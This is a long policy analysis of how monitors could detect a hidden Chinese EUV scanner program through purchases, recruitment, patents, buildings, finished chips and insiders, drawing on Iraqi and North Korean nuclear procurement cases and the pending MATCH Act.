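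Kemp explained the method to MIT News. The two researchers searched North Korean journals, research reports and patents for work on centrifuge technology. To narrow the search, they used propaganda, leaders' travel schedules and state awards to workers, which showed what factories the government cared about. No single finding meant much, but many related ones from the same years suggested a growing capability. They found signs of work on vacuum pumps, motor controls, magnetic bearings and maraging steel, the very strong steel used in rotors. Kemp conceded that some of this evidence showed only research and did not prove factory production.

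Newspaper photographs of Kim Jong-un's visit to a tractor factory showed a flow-forming machine, a rare tool that can make centrifuge rotors. Kemp (2013), in *Is This Where North Korea Makes Its Centrifuges?*, also pointed to a poster that seemed to show rotors, but a later update explained that the caption described an industrial press. Pollack, in *North Korean Flow-Forming Lathes*, warned that nobody could be confident that these machines had made rotors.

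David Albright and Olli Heinonen, two other proliferation experts, thought the conclusion was "likely incorrect, or at least overstated". Albright's institute had learned that North Korea had recently imported restricted machine tools from China, and it suspected that the flow-forming machine was European, according to AFP's *US think tank disputes NKorea nuclear progress report* (2013). Albright and Heinonen also said that nobody knew how much North Korea had stockpiled before controls tightened, according to The Diplomat's *Experts Disagree on Recent North Korean Nuke Advances* (2013).

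Heinonen (2020), in *Annex*, cites Albright's estimate that North Korea's purchases from around 2002 and 2003 could have given it a stockpile large enough for 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges. That would equip four to six plants the size of the one it displayed in 2010. But Heinonen reports no evidence that North Korea bought maraging steel, which fits the view that it made its own.

So a drop in observed purchases had at least three possible explanations: North Korea made the parts, had already bought them, or bought them unnoticed. Trade data alone could not distinguish between these explanations. A monitor looking for scanners would have the same problem. The difference would matter greatly because China would eventually run out of stockpiled parts unless it had a factory making more. Kemp also noted that fewer imports make it harder to estimate how fast even a known program is growing.

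More recently, buildings have given better clues. According to CSIS, work on a new building at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex began in mid-December 2024. By June 2025 the IAEA had noticed that it resembled a known enrichment plant. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports that the agency identified the building's purpose in August 2026 by matching satellite images with photographs that North Korean state media had published after Kim's visit that June. The agency had had no inspectors in the country since 2009.

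This is an impressive result without access, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The building was at a site already under observation, it looked like another plant, and the government released pictures of the inside. The images showed only the building's capacity, up to 28 groups of centrifuges, not how much uranium it enriched.

### Iraq's unnoticed imports

Iraq's secret nuclear program went undetected before the 1991 Gulf War even though it imported a great deal. Its main enrichment method was electromagnetic separation, in which large magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, the lighter ones more sharply. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who uncovered the program, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole nuclear program employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

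*EMIS Procurement*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, reports that Iraq bought more than 5,600 tonnes of soft iron for the magnets from six European companies. Iraq also needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies for its main plant, Tarmiya, but feared that a big order would alarm the sellers' governments. It bought about 40 in small lots from seven companies instead, and copied some of them. It also ordered copper conductors so specialised that its own officials worried, but the Finnish seller apparently never expressed suspicion.

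One European foundry received an order for six large iron pieces from an Iraqi state company and, at about the same time, an order for 28 from another European company. Six of the 28 had exactly the same specifications as the Iraqi pieces. Anyone comparing the two orders would have had good reason to ask why they matched, but the iron was on no nuclear control list, and outside experts had dismissed electromagnetic separation as an unpromising way to make a bomb.

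Trade data revealed little about Iraq's enrichment program even when imports were plentiful, because nobody knew what to look for. Anyone monitoring Chinese scanners could repeat the mistake by watching only for the parts in ASML's design. Still, Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected another enrichment method partly because buying the equipment would attract attention.

Several other kinds of evidence exposed the program. During the war, an American plane on a different mission happened to hit Tarmiya's largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment. After the ceasefire, the first UN inspection team saw that analysts had been wrong to think Tarmiya was a centrifuge or missile plant, but could not be sure what it was. A defector who claimed to have worked on the electromagnetic project made the plant's purpose much easier to work out.

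Overhead images then showed trucks moving large round objects that looked like parts of magnets. The inspectors tried to find the objects, giving at least six hours' notice each time, and Iraq blocked or deceived them. On June 28, 1991, they arrived at a military compound without notice. The guards refused them entry but let some inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Iraqi security men shot at the inspectors as they photographed the convoy. Iraq soon declared its enrichment programs.

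Inspectors found further proof in dust. According to the IAEA's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), they wiped surfaces with cloths and sent the cloths to laboratories, which detected uranium so depleted that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it.

| Program | Did purchases give it away? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, electromagnetic separation | No | A defector, overhead images, a no-notice inspection and dust samples |
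| North Korea, centrifuges | They raised strong suspicion in the early 2000s | North Korea's own tour in 2010; its photographs and satellite images in 2026 |
| China, Shenzhen EUV prototype | Not publicly | People with knowledge of the project, who spoke to Reuters |

### Why a scanner is a different problem

A scanner is far harder to build than a basic centrifuge. Kemp counts more than a dozen countries that have built the centrifuge, but only one company, ASML, sells EUV scanners. ASML told Reuters that it took nearly two decades and billions of euros to get from its first EUV prototype, built in 2001, to commercial chips. The history of centrifuges therefore probably makes independence from imports look easier and closer than it is for EUV.

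Kemp's reasoning may apply better later. Scanner technology keeps advancing, but an agreement might ban any undeclared machine that could make a particular year's AI chips. That standard would stay fixed while Chinese factories improved, just as the 1960s centrifuge stayed the same while other countries caught up.

A working scanner also offers more opportunities for detection than a small centrifuge plant. According to Davis and Kay, a thousand or so centrifuges can make enough material for several bombs a year and are relatively easy to conceal. *The gas centrifuge and the nonproliferation of nuclear weapons* calls secret centrifuge plants "virtually impossible to detect with technical intelligence tools". A scanner needs a whole fab around it, with etching machines, clean air and regular deliveries of chemicals, and it has to run for months to produce enough chips to matter.

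However, a scanner leaves no trace as distinctive as enriched uranium. Tin, hydrogen and photoresist are ordinary materials in the electronics industry, so swabbing a factory floor would rarely prove that a scanner had been there. China also has many legitimate chip factories among which to hide a secret one, whereas a large, unexplained plant in Iraq had few innocent explanations.

### Specialists who change jobs

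Iraq also had a centrifuge program, which foreign specialists transformed. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, describes the help it got from two Germans who had worked on centrifuges at the engineering firm MAN. Walter Busse was retired and needed consulting work, reportedly because of a son's money problems, and Bruno Stemmler resented MAN's management. They flew to Baghdad in August 1988, and Stemmler brought a stack of centrifuge documents 20 to 30 centimetres thick. Iraq then turned to a much better design, though it kept working on its outdated one until it had proved that technology.

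The Shenzhen EUV project depended on former ASML staff in much the same way. Reuters' sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. In 2019 China began a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, offering help with buying a home and a signing bonus of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). Two ASML employees in the Netherlands said Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. The prototype was complete in early 2025, so a monitor who heard about these approaches when they began could have had about five years' warning that someone was seeking EUV expertise.

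The project hid its recruits once they arrived. One engineer received an identity card in a false name along with the signing bonus, and found former ASML colleagues using aliases too. Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what they were building, or even that they were there. Huawei keeps its teams apart so that they do not know about each other's work. Staff on its chip teams often sleep at the workplace and are not allowed to go home during the week. Those on the most sensitive tasks have limited access to phones.

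Some specialists' work is still visible in patent filings. Lin Nan, who used to head light source technology at ASML, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. Lin's EUV light source is still at the laboratory stage. A monitor can learn from such filings which designs Chinese researchers are pursuing, and so which purchases to watch for. But the patents describe open research and do not show whether anyone has built a secret scanner. Officials running a secret program could also tell their scientists to stop filing to avoid detection.

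Pollack and Kemp's method would therefore be harder to use on China than on North Korea. Even for North Korea they needed a filter to cope with the volume of documents, and China publishes far more. AI systems can now search huge numbers of patents, job advertisements and public tenders, but activity that is common in China is weak evidence of an undeclared program, however much of it they find. Thousands of Chinese engineers work openly on lasers, optics and precision stages, and almost any combination of their projects could look like a scanner program to someone who expected to find one.

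Outsiders also have limited rights to track people. European privacy laws restrict how far ASML can track former employees, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but the engineer filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still operates in Beijing with government support.

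The employer could instead ask current staff to report unusual job offers. If a recruiter wants someone with experience of EUV collector mirrors, offers a very large bonus and will not name the workplace, the employee's report is a useful warning even if they refuse the job. This approach does not require following employees home or monitoring retired colleagues.

Staff will report recruitment attempts only if they trust the people who receive the reports, and this is one practical reason not to treat nationality as evidence. Reuters' sources described Chinese-born retirees as prime recruitment targets. But suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 Chinese-born engineers leave ASML over ten years and 30 of them join a secret program. A monitor who flagged all 1,000 would be wrong about 970 of them. The engineers most likely to be approached by recruiters would also have good reason not to report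 it, because they might become suspects.

A narrower test, flagging only former employees with rare EUV skills whose current employer nobody could identify, would be fairer and more accurate. If it flagged 40 people and 20 of them were in the program, half the flags would be right. Nationality would also miss many recruits. Busse and Stemmler were German, and money and resentment explain their conduct better than nationality does. Official citizenship can also mislead, since two people told Reuters that China had given passports to some naturalised citizens of other countries and let them keep both passports.

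Personnel signals will also fade over time. The graduates who take scanner parts apart in Shenzhen are learning how the machines work. Once enough engineers like them can build a scanner, the program will no longer need to recruit from ASML. Unusual recruitment may then disappear, just as foreign orders do when a Chinese supplier learns to make a part. This weakens the argument for shifting detection from trade to people.

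### Buildings and electricity

Satellite images can show construction, cooling equipment, power lines and traffic, but they can't show a scanner working indoors. The Shenzhen prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, but a building large enough to hold it would not stand out in an industrial city. Images would be more useful for finding a new fab in a remote area, where there would be fewer innocent explanations for it. A government that wanted secrecy could avoid this kind of detection by putting the scanner in an existing fab.

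Power use is a weak clue for the same reason. Tarmiya had its own 175-megawatt substation, and the power supply helped inspectors work out what the building was for. An EUV scanner uses about 1.2 megawatts on average, less than a hundredth as much. The rest of a fab uses much more than the scanner, but so do legitimate fabs and data centres. Electricity records could help inspectors check a site they already suspected, but are unlikely to help them find one building among thousands.

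### What a finished chip can show

Laboratories can learn a lot about a chip by cutting it open and measuring it under an electron microscope. In 2023 the consultancy TechInsights examined the processor from a Huawei phone this way and found that SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometre-class process.

The measurements can also help show which type of scanner made the chip. In one exposure, an immersion machine can print lines no closer than about 76 nanometres from centre to centre (twice its smallest feature of 38 nanometres). A fab can space lines more closely through multiple patterning, but this tends to leave slightly uneven gaps and works best with straight, parallel lines. EUV can print many of the same layers in one exposure and allows more varied shapes. A specialist who found several signs of EUV in a chip would have strong evidence of a hidden EUV scanner, provided the chip did not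 come from a foreign fab.

The method is much weaker for immersion scanners. A chip from an undeclared Chinese machine could look almost the same as one from a declared ASML machine, particularly if the fab used similar masks, resist and etching equipment. Inspectors would have to count chips instead. If declared fabs could have made at most 500,000 AI chips and inspectors found 550,000, at least 50,000 came from somewhere else. Under the MIRI draft, every new AI chip would be tracked to a declared data centre, so even one untracked chip would justify an investigation.

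These checks come late because the scanner must already work, the fab needs months to process each wafer, and somebody must then get hold of a chip. A government could make that last step harder by keeping every chip in a secret data centre. The hypothetical scanner with a 100-watt light source could make about 175,000 working chips in a year, so the violation would already be large if the first chip was found a year after production began.

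*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a similar point about monitoring the training of AI models. If monitors discover a banned training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they are too late to prevent it. Finished chips are likewise more useful for proving a violation, or estimating its size, than for preventing it.

### How the signals compare

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases above.

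| Signal | When it appears | How distinctive it is | How a program can hide it | What a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign purchases | Before the scanner works; later for resist | High for a few parts, low for most | Intermediaries, stockpiles, Chinese parts | Sellers' records and customs declarations |
| Recruitment | Often years before a prototype | High for rare skills, low otherwise | False names, vague job offers | Reports from staff and employers |
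| Patents and papers | During research | Low to moderate | Stop publishing | Public databases and technical experts |
| Buildings and power | During construction and operation | Low in an industrial area | Use an existing fab | Satellite images and electricity records |
| Finished chips | After production begins | High for EUV, low for immersion | Keep the chips in a secret data centre | Chips to examine or count |

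None of the signals in the table can fully replace purchases. Recruitment can give earlier warning, but it is hard to follow once the recruits disappear into a compound. Finished chips can provide better proof, but they appear too late to prevent much of the harm. Moving away from trade would also give up evidence from the few purchases that are still distinctive, such as EUV resist, and collecting sellers' records takes less work than searching a country the size of China.

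The signals are most useful together because each can narrow where to look for the others. Suppose a Japanese company reports that an unfamiliar Chinese customer keeps asking for EUV resist. The delivery address may be a warehouse rather than the scanner's location, but it narrows the search from thousands of buildings to one district. Satellite images might then show a recently converted factory there, and a former ASML employee might recall a recruiter mentioning the same city. No single clue proves anything, but together they could justify an inspection if they came from separate sources.

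Someone who already suspects a site can also easily misread ordinary details as confirmation, as the North Korean poster showed. Wartime analysts likewise guessed that Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. They correctly judged that the site was important but mistook its purpose, which only people on the ground could establish.

### Inspections and insiders under an agreement

An agreement could give monitors better tools than any of these remote signals, including on-site inspections. An inspector in the right building can see a scanner, read its serial numbers and ask who made it. It would also be hard to move a scanner before inspectors arrived. Iraq hid magnet parts by loading them onto trucks, but a working scanner is delicate and takes months to set up. Even if the owner had a day's notice, inspectors might find a half-dismantled machine or an empty clean room that the owner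 could not explain.

The right to inspect is of little use if nobody exercises it. Before 1991 the IAEA had authority to call special inspections but had never used it, and there is no record that any country asked for one in Iraq. Its staff regularly visited declared reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraq did secret enrichment research on the same site. Inspectors looking for scanners should therefore be able to see all of a declared fab, since an undeclared machine could be in the next room.

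China would be unlikely to accept the terms that the UN imposed on Iraq, which had just lost a war. Those terms in theory let inspectors enter any facility in the country, but the inspectors still had to negotiate constantly for access. Daley explains that governments that want an agreement may still resist inspections because the access that proves compliance can also reveal military and commercial secrets. An inspector searching a fab for scanners could learn about its production methods and customers. Inspectors could limit this by recording only the number, type and serial numbers of the machines, and by letting the owner check what they took away.

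Politics partly determines how many inspections are enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The countries failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the hardest to verify. A scanner agreement could fail in the same way if one side treated every imaginable hiding place as a reason for more access.

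Insiders can tell inspectors where to go. Suppose 2,000 people know enough to expose a hidden program, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. If the program divides the work so that only 200 people know enough to expose it, the chance falls to 18 percent. Isolating the teams is therefore an effective precaution for the program, and a reporting channel should accept fragments of information from people who do not know what they are helping to build.

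Insiders can be wrong about important details. When German authorities and journalists asked Stemmler in 1990 where Iraq's centrifuge laboratory was, he put it in the wrong part of the Baghdad area because the Iraqi drivers had taken a roundabout route. Outsiders found the site only after the war. They did not understand its full importance until 1995, four years into inspections, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the program, defected.

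An agreement could encourage reports by protecting witnesses and their families, paying for useful information and forbidding retaliation. A ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce inside China, so the best sources may be recruits who have returned to Europe or refused an offer. Recruits may know more than their employers intended. The engineer in Shenzhen who was given a false name recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using false names, and could presumably have identified them to an inspector.

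## How long purchases will reveal a hidden program

Foreign orders can reveal a hidden scanner program only while its builder still needs to buy from abroad. That period is the procurement window. Most published forecasts are about when a Chinese-built scanner will produce its first advanced chips, but the builder may finish buying abroad years before then.

### How to date the end of the window

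Take one distinctive part, such as a projection lens. A program stops buying it abroad when Chinese firms can supply it in volume (enough for every scanner in the program, with spares) or when the program has stockpiled enough, whichever happens first. The monitor needs to notice only one order, so the window stays open until the program has made its last foreign purchase of any distinctive part:

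last purchase of a part = the earlier of its volume-supply date and its stockpile date

end of the window = the latest of these last purchases

Only parts with few innocent buyers count. Parts salvaged from scanners already in China count towards the stockpile.

A stockpile has to last until a Chinese version of the part is available or the program ends, so the program can store less as Chinese suppliers get closer to making the part. The invented program described earlier has four scanners that each wear out two laser chambers a year, so it would have to store 40 chambers if a Chinese one were five years away, but only 16 if it were two years away. If the stockpile is too small, foreign orders stop only until it runs out. With 24 chambers stored and a Chinese chamber still five years away, the program would have to return to foreign sellers after three years, which would reopen the window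 for detecting it through its purchases.

A monitor also cannot use the window until somebody can read the sellers' records. If an agreement takes effect in 2030 and the program makes its last purchase in 2032, the monitor has two years, no matter how long the program had already been buying.

### Illustration: five parts with invented dates

Suppose a hidden EUV program needs five distinctive parts. All the dates are invented.

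| Part | Chinese volume supply | Stockpile complete | Last foreign purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen pumps | 2029 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Drive laser | 2028 | 2029 | 2028 |
| Stage grating plates | 2030 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Projection mirrors | 2034 | 2031 | 2031 |
| EUV photoresist | 2033 | Never, because it expires | 2033 |

Purchases could reveal a hidden program until its last order for resist in 2033, but they become much less useful before then. In 2027 the monitor could catch an order for any of the five parts. From 2029 it could catch only orders for mirrors and resist, and from 2032 only orders for resist. A monitor without access to the resist makers' records would have no orders to find after 2031.

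Suppose the program learns to store the resist's dry ingredients and finishes a stockpile of them in 2029. Mirrors then become the last part it has to buy abroad, and the window for detecting it through purchases closes in 2031, two years earlier. If the program can't store resist and Chinese chemists take until 2037 to make it, the window stays open until then, even though nothing has changed for the other four parts.

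Most delays would not change when the window closes. If Chinese hydrogen pumps also slipped to 2037, it would still close in 2033, because the program had all the pumps it needed by 2027. News that a Chinese supplier is struggling therefore matters to a monitor mainly when the part is hard to store and likely to be the last one missing.

Real dates are uncertain, which tends to lengthen the window. If each of five parts has an even chance of reaching volume supply by 2030, and the chances are independent, the probability that all five do is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. But the same funding and engineers affect several parts, so the probability would be higher, up to 50 percent if all five succeed or fail together. Stockpiles also raise the chance that the window closes early. If the program has already stored three of the parts, only the other two have to reach volume supply by 2030, and the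 probability is 25 percent even if they are independent.

### One machine, a fleet and its upkeep

How long purchases will reveal a hidden program also depends on the program's goal. Building one research machine, equipping a production line and keeping that line running require different purchases, which will reveal the program for different lengths of time.

A research machine needs one working example of each part, and worn or salvaged parts may be good enough. The team in Shenzhen completed its EUV prototype in early 2025, so it must have bought or salvaged most of the parts by then, at least three years before the government's target date for a working chip. The team may still need foreign help to improve the optics. Chinese firms have already built several immersion DUV machines, and a secret laboratory that wanted one more could probably find all the parts inside China.

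A production fleet needs the same parts many times over. Aishengna's plan to make about 20 immersion scanners in 2027 will test whether Chinese companies can supply projection lenses in volume, because each scanner needs one. If Aishengna delivers them, and ASML's machines and spare lenses in China are all accounted for, then Chinese lens makers have probably reached volume supply and lens purchases are no longer the best warning sign of hidden immersion scanners. If it delivers only a few, or if lenses go missing from older machines, lens purchases can still reveal a hidden program. The crude extrapolation from China's first 193-nanometre lens suggested that China would have an immersion lens in 2032.

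Scanners need spare parts and resist for as long as they run. The available evidence on how quickly they fail without foreign support concerns ASML's machines and comes mostly from advocates of tighter controls. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that ending ASML's maintenance would significantly degrade China's fleet of immersion scanners in a year, whereas continued servicing could keep machines running for as long as 30 years. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) expects the loss of servicing, along with tighter sales rules, to make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

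*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, is more sceptical. ASML mostly hires its field engineers in China locally, so if the company left, Chinese fabs could hire them. Replacement parts would be a bigger problem. Immersion scanners use up their excimer lasers, and ASML's engineers fit new ones from Cymer or Gigaphoton. RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised sellers already trade in parts made from leaked designs. But ChinaTalk concedes that China would have the most trouble with lithography, and that losing ASML's machines could stop its advanced chipmaking for some years.

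A hidden Chinese scanner would probably depend less on foreign maintenance than these estimates suggest. ASML's engineers would never have serviced it, and its builder could choose parts that would be easier to replace. Any foreign laser or lens in it would still be hard to replace.

The table gives a judgement of where each window stood in December 2026.

| Purpose | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
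| One research machine | Closed | Nearly closed, apart from better optics |
| Production fleet | Open for lenses and lasers; likely to close between 2028 and 2032 | Open, probably into the early 2030s |
| Upkeep | Of little use, because ordinary fabs order the same spares and resist | Open until a Chinese laboratory can make usable EUV resist |

The EUV upkeep window could be the longest if the program has to wait for a commercial resist industry, or one of the shortest if it needs only one good group of chemists.

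### What the forecasts predict

People have been setting dates for Chinese EUV for more than a decade. The earliest date in the table comes from a 2015 government roadmap quoted in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

| Who | When | Forecast or goal | What it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government roadmap | 2015 | Before 2030 | Domestic production of EUV equipment |
| Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive | December 2024 | China 10 to 15 years behind the West | Advanced chipmaking without EUV imports |
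| Fouquet | April 2025 | Many years | EUV technology |
| Reuters' sources | December 2025 | 2028 officially, 2030 realistically | Working chips from the prototype |
| CNAS | December 2025 | 2030 at the earliest | Commercial viability |
| Most experts asked by The Economist | July 2026 | Possibly a decade | A fully functional machine |
| Langdao Silex's exhibition staff | October 2026 | 2029 to 2031 | Mass production of a light source |
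| Korean experts interviewed by Jo | October 2026 | Not within a decade | A commercially viable scanner |

These estimates are less independent than they appear. CNAS was commenting on the Reuters story and seems to have taken its 2030 date from there. But Reuters' sources gave 2030 as a realistic date for working chips, while CNAS gave it as the earliest date for commercial viability, which normally comes later.

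Several of the forecasters also have something to gain. Langdao wants investors. ASML benefits if shareholders think a Chinese rival is far away, and if governments think export controls are bringing that rival closer. Ahn Jin-ho, the EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. He recalled the excitement a few years ago over a Chinese argon fluoride scanner, and said he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

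Some of the 2015 roadmap's deadlines have passed, so they can be compared with actual progress. The roadmap called for domestic production of immersion scanners before 2025. Production reportedly began in mid-2026, about a year and a half late, and Chinese fabs are still testing the machines. The roadmap also called for half of 90-nanometre lithography machines to be Chinese before 2020, but SMEE claimed mass production of its 90-nanometre scanner only in May 2025, more than five years late. If EUV is delayed by similar amounts, production would start between mid-2031 and mid-2035. Two cases are a weak basis for a forecast. EUV is much harder than either, but the government now spends far more on the problem than it did in 2015.

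Almost all of these dates are for chips or finished machines, so a monitor has to work backwards to estimate the purchase dates. Suppose a fleet prints its first chips in 2032 and its builder needs two years to assemble and tune the scanners. The builder would then need its mirrors and lasers by about 2030, and would probably have ordered any foreign ones earlier. After that, a monitor could find only purchases of resist and spares. A secret program may not have to wait for the "commercially viable" scanner that the Korean experts doubt.

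Purchases can also keep revealing a program after it makes its first chips. Most news reports would call a Chinese scanner with a salvaged Zeiss lens a success, but its builder would still need another foreign lens for the next scanner. A monitor should therefore keep watching trade after China announces its first EUV chip.

AI could bring all of these dates forward. Scher and Thiergart worry that it could lead to new ways of making chips, and it could presumably also help engineers design lenses or resists. But polishing a mirror and testing whether a lens darkens over several years would still take time.

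### Do export controls speed up Chinese suppliers?

In 2021 CSET, the Georgetown research centre, recommended that the United States and its allies control exports of scanner components, such as the light sources, laser amplifiers and optics for EUV scanners and the light sources for immersion scanners. China was already trying to make these parts itself. CSET expected this to be slow and expensive, and importing the parts would let China skip the work.

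CSET listed five things that could help Chinese toolmakers catch up: components, subsidies, copied technology, experienced staff and cooperation with chip factories (fabs). A toolmaker needs years of feedback from a working fab to make a machine reliable, and in 2021 Chinese toolmakers struggled to find fabs willing to give it. Export controls can keep components from these toolmakers, but they have since made fabs such as SMIC more willing to cooperate.

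Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich put more weight on this side effect in their CSIS report, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. They argue that broad American controls have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American chipmaking tools, as Chinese buyers replace them with tools from Chinese or third-country suppliers. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the report, and both would gain from looser rules. The effect is still plausible, because a fab that fears losing a supplier has reason to line up another.

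The buyer's choice of replacement matters a good deal to a monitor. If a builder swaps an American laser for a Japanese one, the monitor can still look for a foreign sales record, but in Japan instead of the United States. If the builder switches to China's RSLaser, there is no foreign record to find. Reinsch and colleagues are also writing about tools for fabs, where Chinese firms have done well in etching and deposition. But a scanner builder cannot switch to a Chinese projection lens until somebody in China can make a good enough one.

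The other CSIS report argues that China's drive for self-sufficiency came before the American controls. The 2015 roadmap set its targets for scanners before the United States restricted chip sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, which CSIS treats as the start of the modern controls. A government plan from 2006 had already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. China also came to dominate the equipment for making solar cells without any American controls on it, so a lack of controls doesn't keep a country dependent.

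Spending data support the same conclusion. Research spending at China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. CSIS suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese firms want local equipment without stopping them from getting foreign help, while those of 2022 and 2023 also cut off much of that help. But CSIS acknowledges that the data fit other explanations. The data also leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, the companies that matter most for scanners.

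Export controls can change a company's behaviour before they apply to it. In 2019, when the memory maker YMTC faced no significant US controls, it began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. The campaign occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. The company was reacting to what had happened to ZTE and to what might happen next. Keeping component sales legal so that a monitor could watch them would not necessarily calm such fears.

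The argument continued in 2026 over the MATCH Act, the US bill to align allied controls. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it has a strong interest in this conclusion. CNAS answers the general argument with "that ship has sailed", because China will pursue its own scanners whatever the rules. It adds that without foreign maintenance, China would have to divide its few top lithography engineers between repairing old machines and building new ones.

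That last point may be only half right. If ASML's local engineers lost their jobs, some would probably join Chinese toolmakers and bring years of practical knowledge with them. CSET counted this kind of experience among its five. The net effect depends on how many of them know how to build a scanner rather than repair one.

Overall, component controls have probably delayed the hardest parts. A firm that lacks the skill to polish a lens can't do it however motivated it is, and a builder that could buy the lens freely would have finished its scanner sooner. For easier parts, such as pumps, controls may well have made Chinese substitutes available earlier.

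Controls can also close the window by prompting Chinese buyers to stockpile. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM (another Dutch toolmaker) said that Chinese customers were still working through the equipment and spare parts they had rushed to buy. In the formula above, stockpiling moves the stockpile date earlier without changing the volume-supply date. A widely expected control may therefore shorten the window even if it does nothing for Chinese suppliers.

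### The MATCH Act

The bill's full name is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. Congress had not passed it by December 5, 2026, and its wording could still change. The most detailed recent version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which a congressman proposed in June adding to the annual defence bill.

Under that text, US agencies would have 90 days to list "key chokepoint" equipment and components, and would then review it every year for five years. The list would include equipment that existing US rules already name, plus any item that neither China nor any other "country of concern" makes "in high volume" and with capabilities comparable to the American or allied product. The agencies would have to consider deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers, among other parts. An earlier draft, the U.S. House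 of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), compared Chinese products with those of the global market leader instead.

This test is close to the definition of volume supply used here, so the annual review could help a monitor. If the agencies dropped immersion light sources from the list, that would be a sign that the tripwire had failed. But the sign might come too late, because a secret program might already be using a Chinese laser that wore out twice as fast as Cymer's and so did not count as comparable.

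The text would also close much of the gap that McGuire described, in which allied firms could sell general-purpose parts to Chinese toolmakers. It defines a restricted "facility" to include any Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. Exporters would need a licence to send such a facility almost anything with American content or technology, and officials would normally refuse. Moving a listed item within China would also require a licence, but a company secretly salvaging parts is unlikely to apply for one.

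Allies would get a deadline to adopt matching controls. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies, on the grounds that their machines depend on American technology. The June text allows 240 days, with one possible extension of 60. Later reports put the deadline at 150 days. Either way, buyers would have months to stockpile, a risk the text mentions. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion scanners a year, Chinese fabs could receive roughly 37 more in 150 days, or 59 in 240.

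Servicing has been the most disputed part. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators softened it, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned outright. The two House texts already use licences, but applications would be judged by the same standard as exports and normally refused. For a monitor, the number of licences granted matters more than the wording, because each approved visit would record which scanner the engineers saw, where it stood and which parts they replaced.

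In July the managers of the Senate's defence bill planned to include the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed the act and two related bills on AI chips. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, then backed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes his support as the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them to the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act now looks more likely than not to become law. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, expected the final vote before the year-end recess.

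The allies whose records a monitor would need are unhappy about the bill. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that it goes "way too far" and that the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls through discussion. ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf are all European, and a government that feels bullied over sales may be slower to share its companies' customer records.

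The June text would expire five years after it became law. If that version passed in December 2026, it would lapse at the end of 2031, around when the window for a Chinese EUV fleet may be closing.

### Allow the sale or block it?

A government that learns of an order for a distinctive part can allow the sale and record it, or refuse it. If it allows the sale, later purchases can still reveal the program, but the builder gets a part it needs. Refusing the sale delays the builder but makes its next attempt harder to detect.

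The choice between recording sales and banning them depends on how long a ban would delay a hidden program and how much it would lower the chance of discovering it. As an invented example, suppose a hidden scanner would run for all of a five-year period if sales were recorded, and a ban would delay it by two years. Suppose also that the monitor would have a 50 percent chance of discovering the program before it makes chips if sales were recorded, but only a 10 percent chance under a ban.

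| | Ban | Recorded sales |
|---|---|---|
| Years of chip production if nobody stops the program | 3 | 5 |
| Chance of discovery before production | 10% | 50% |
| Expected years of production if discovery always stops the program | 2.7 | 2.5 |
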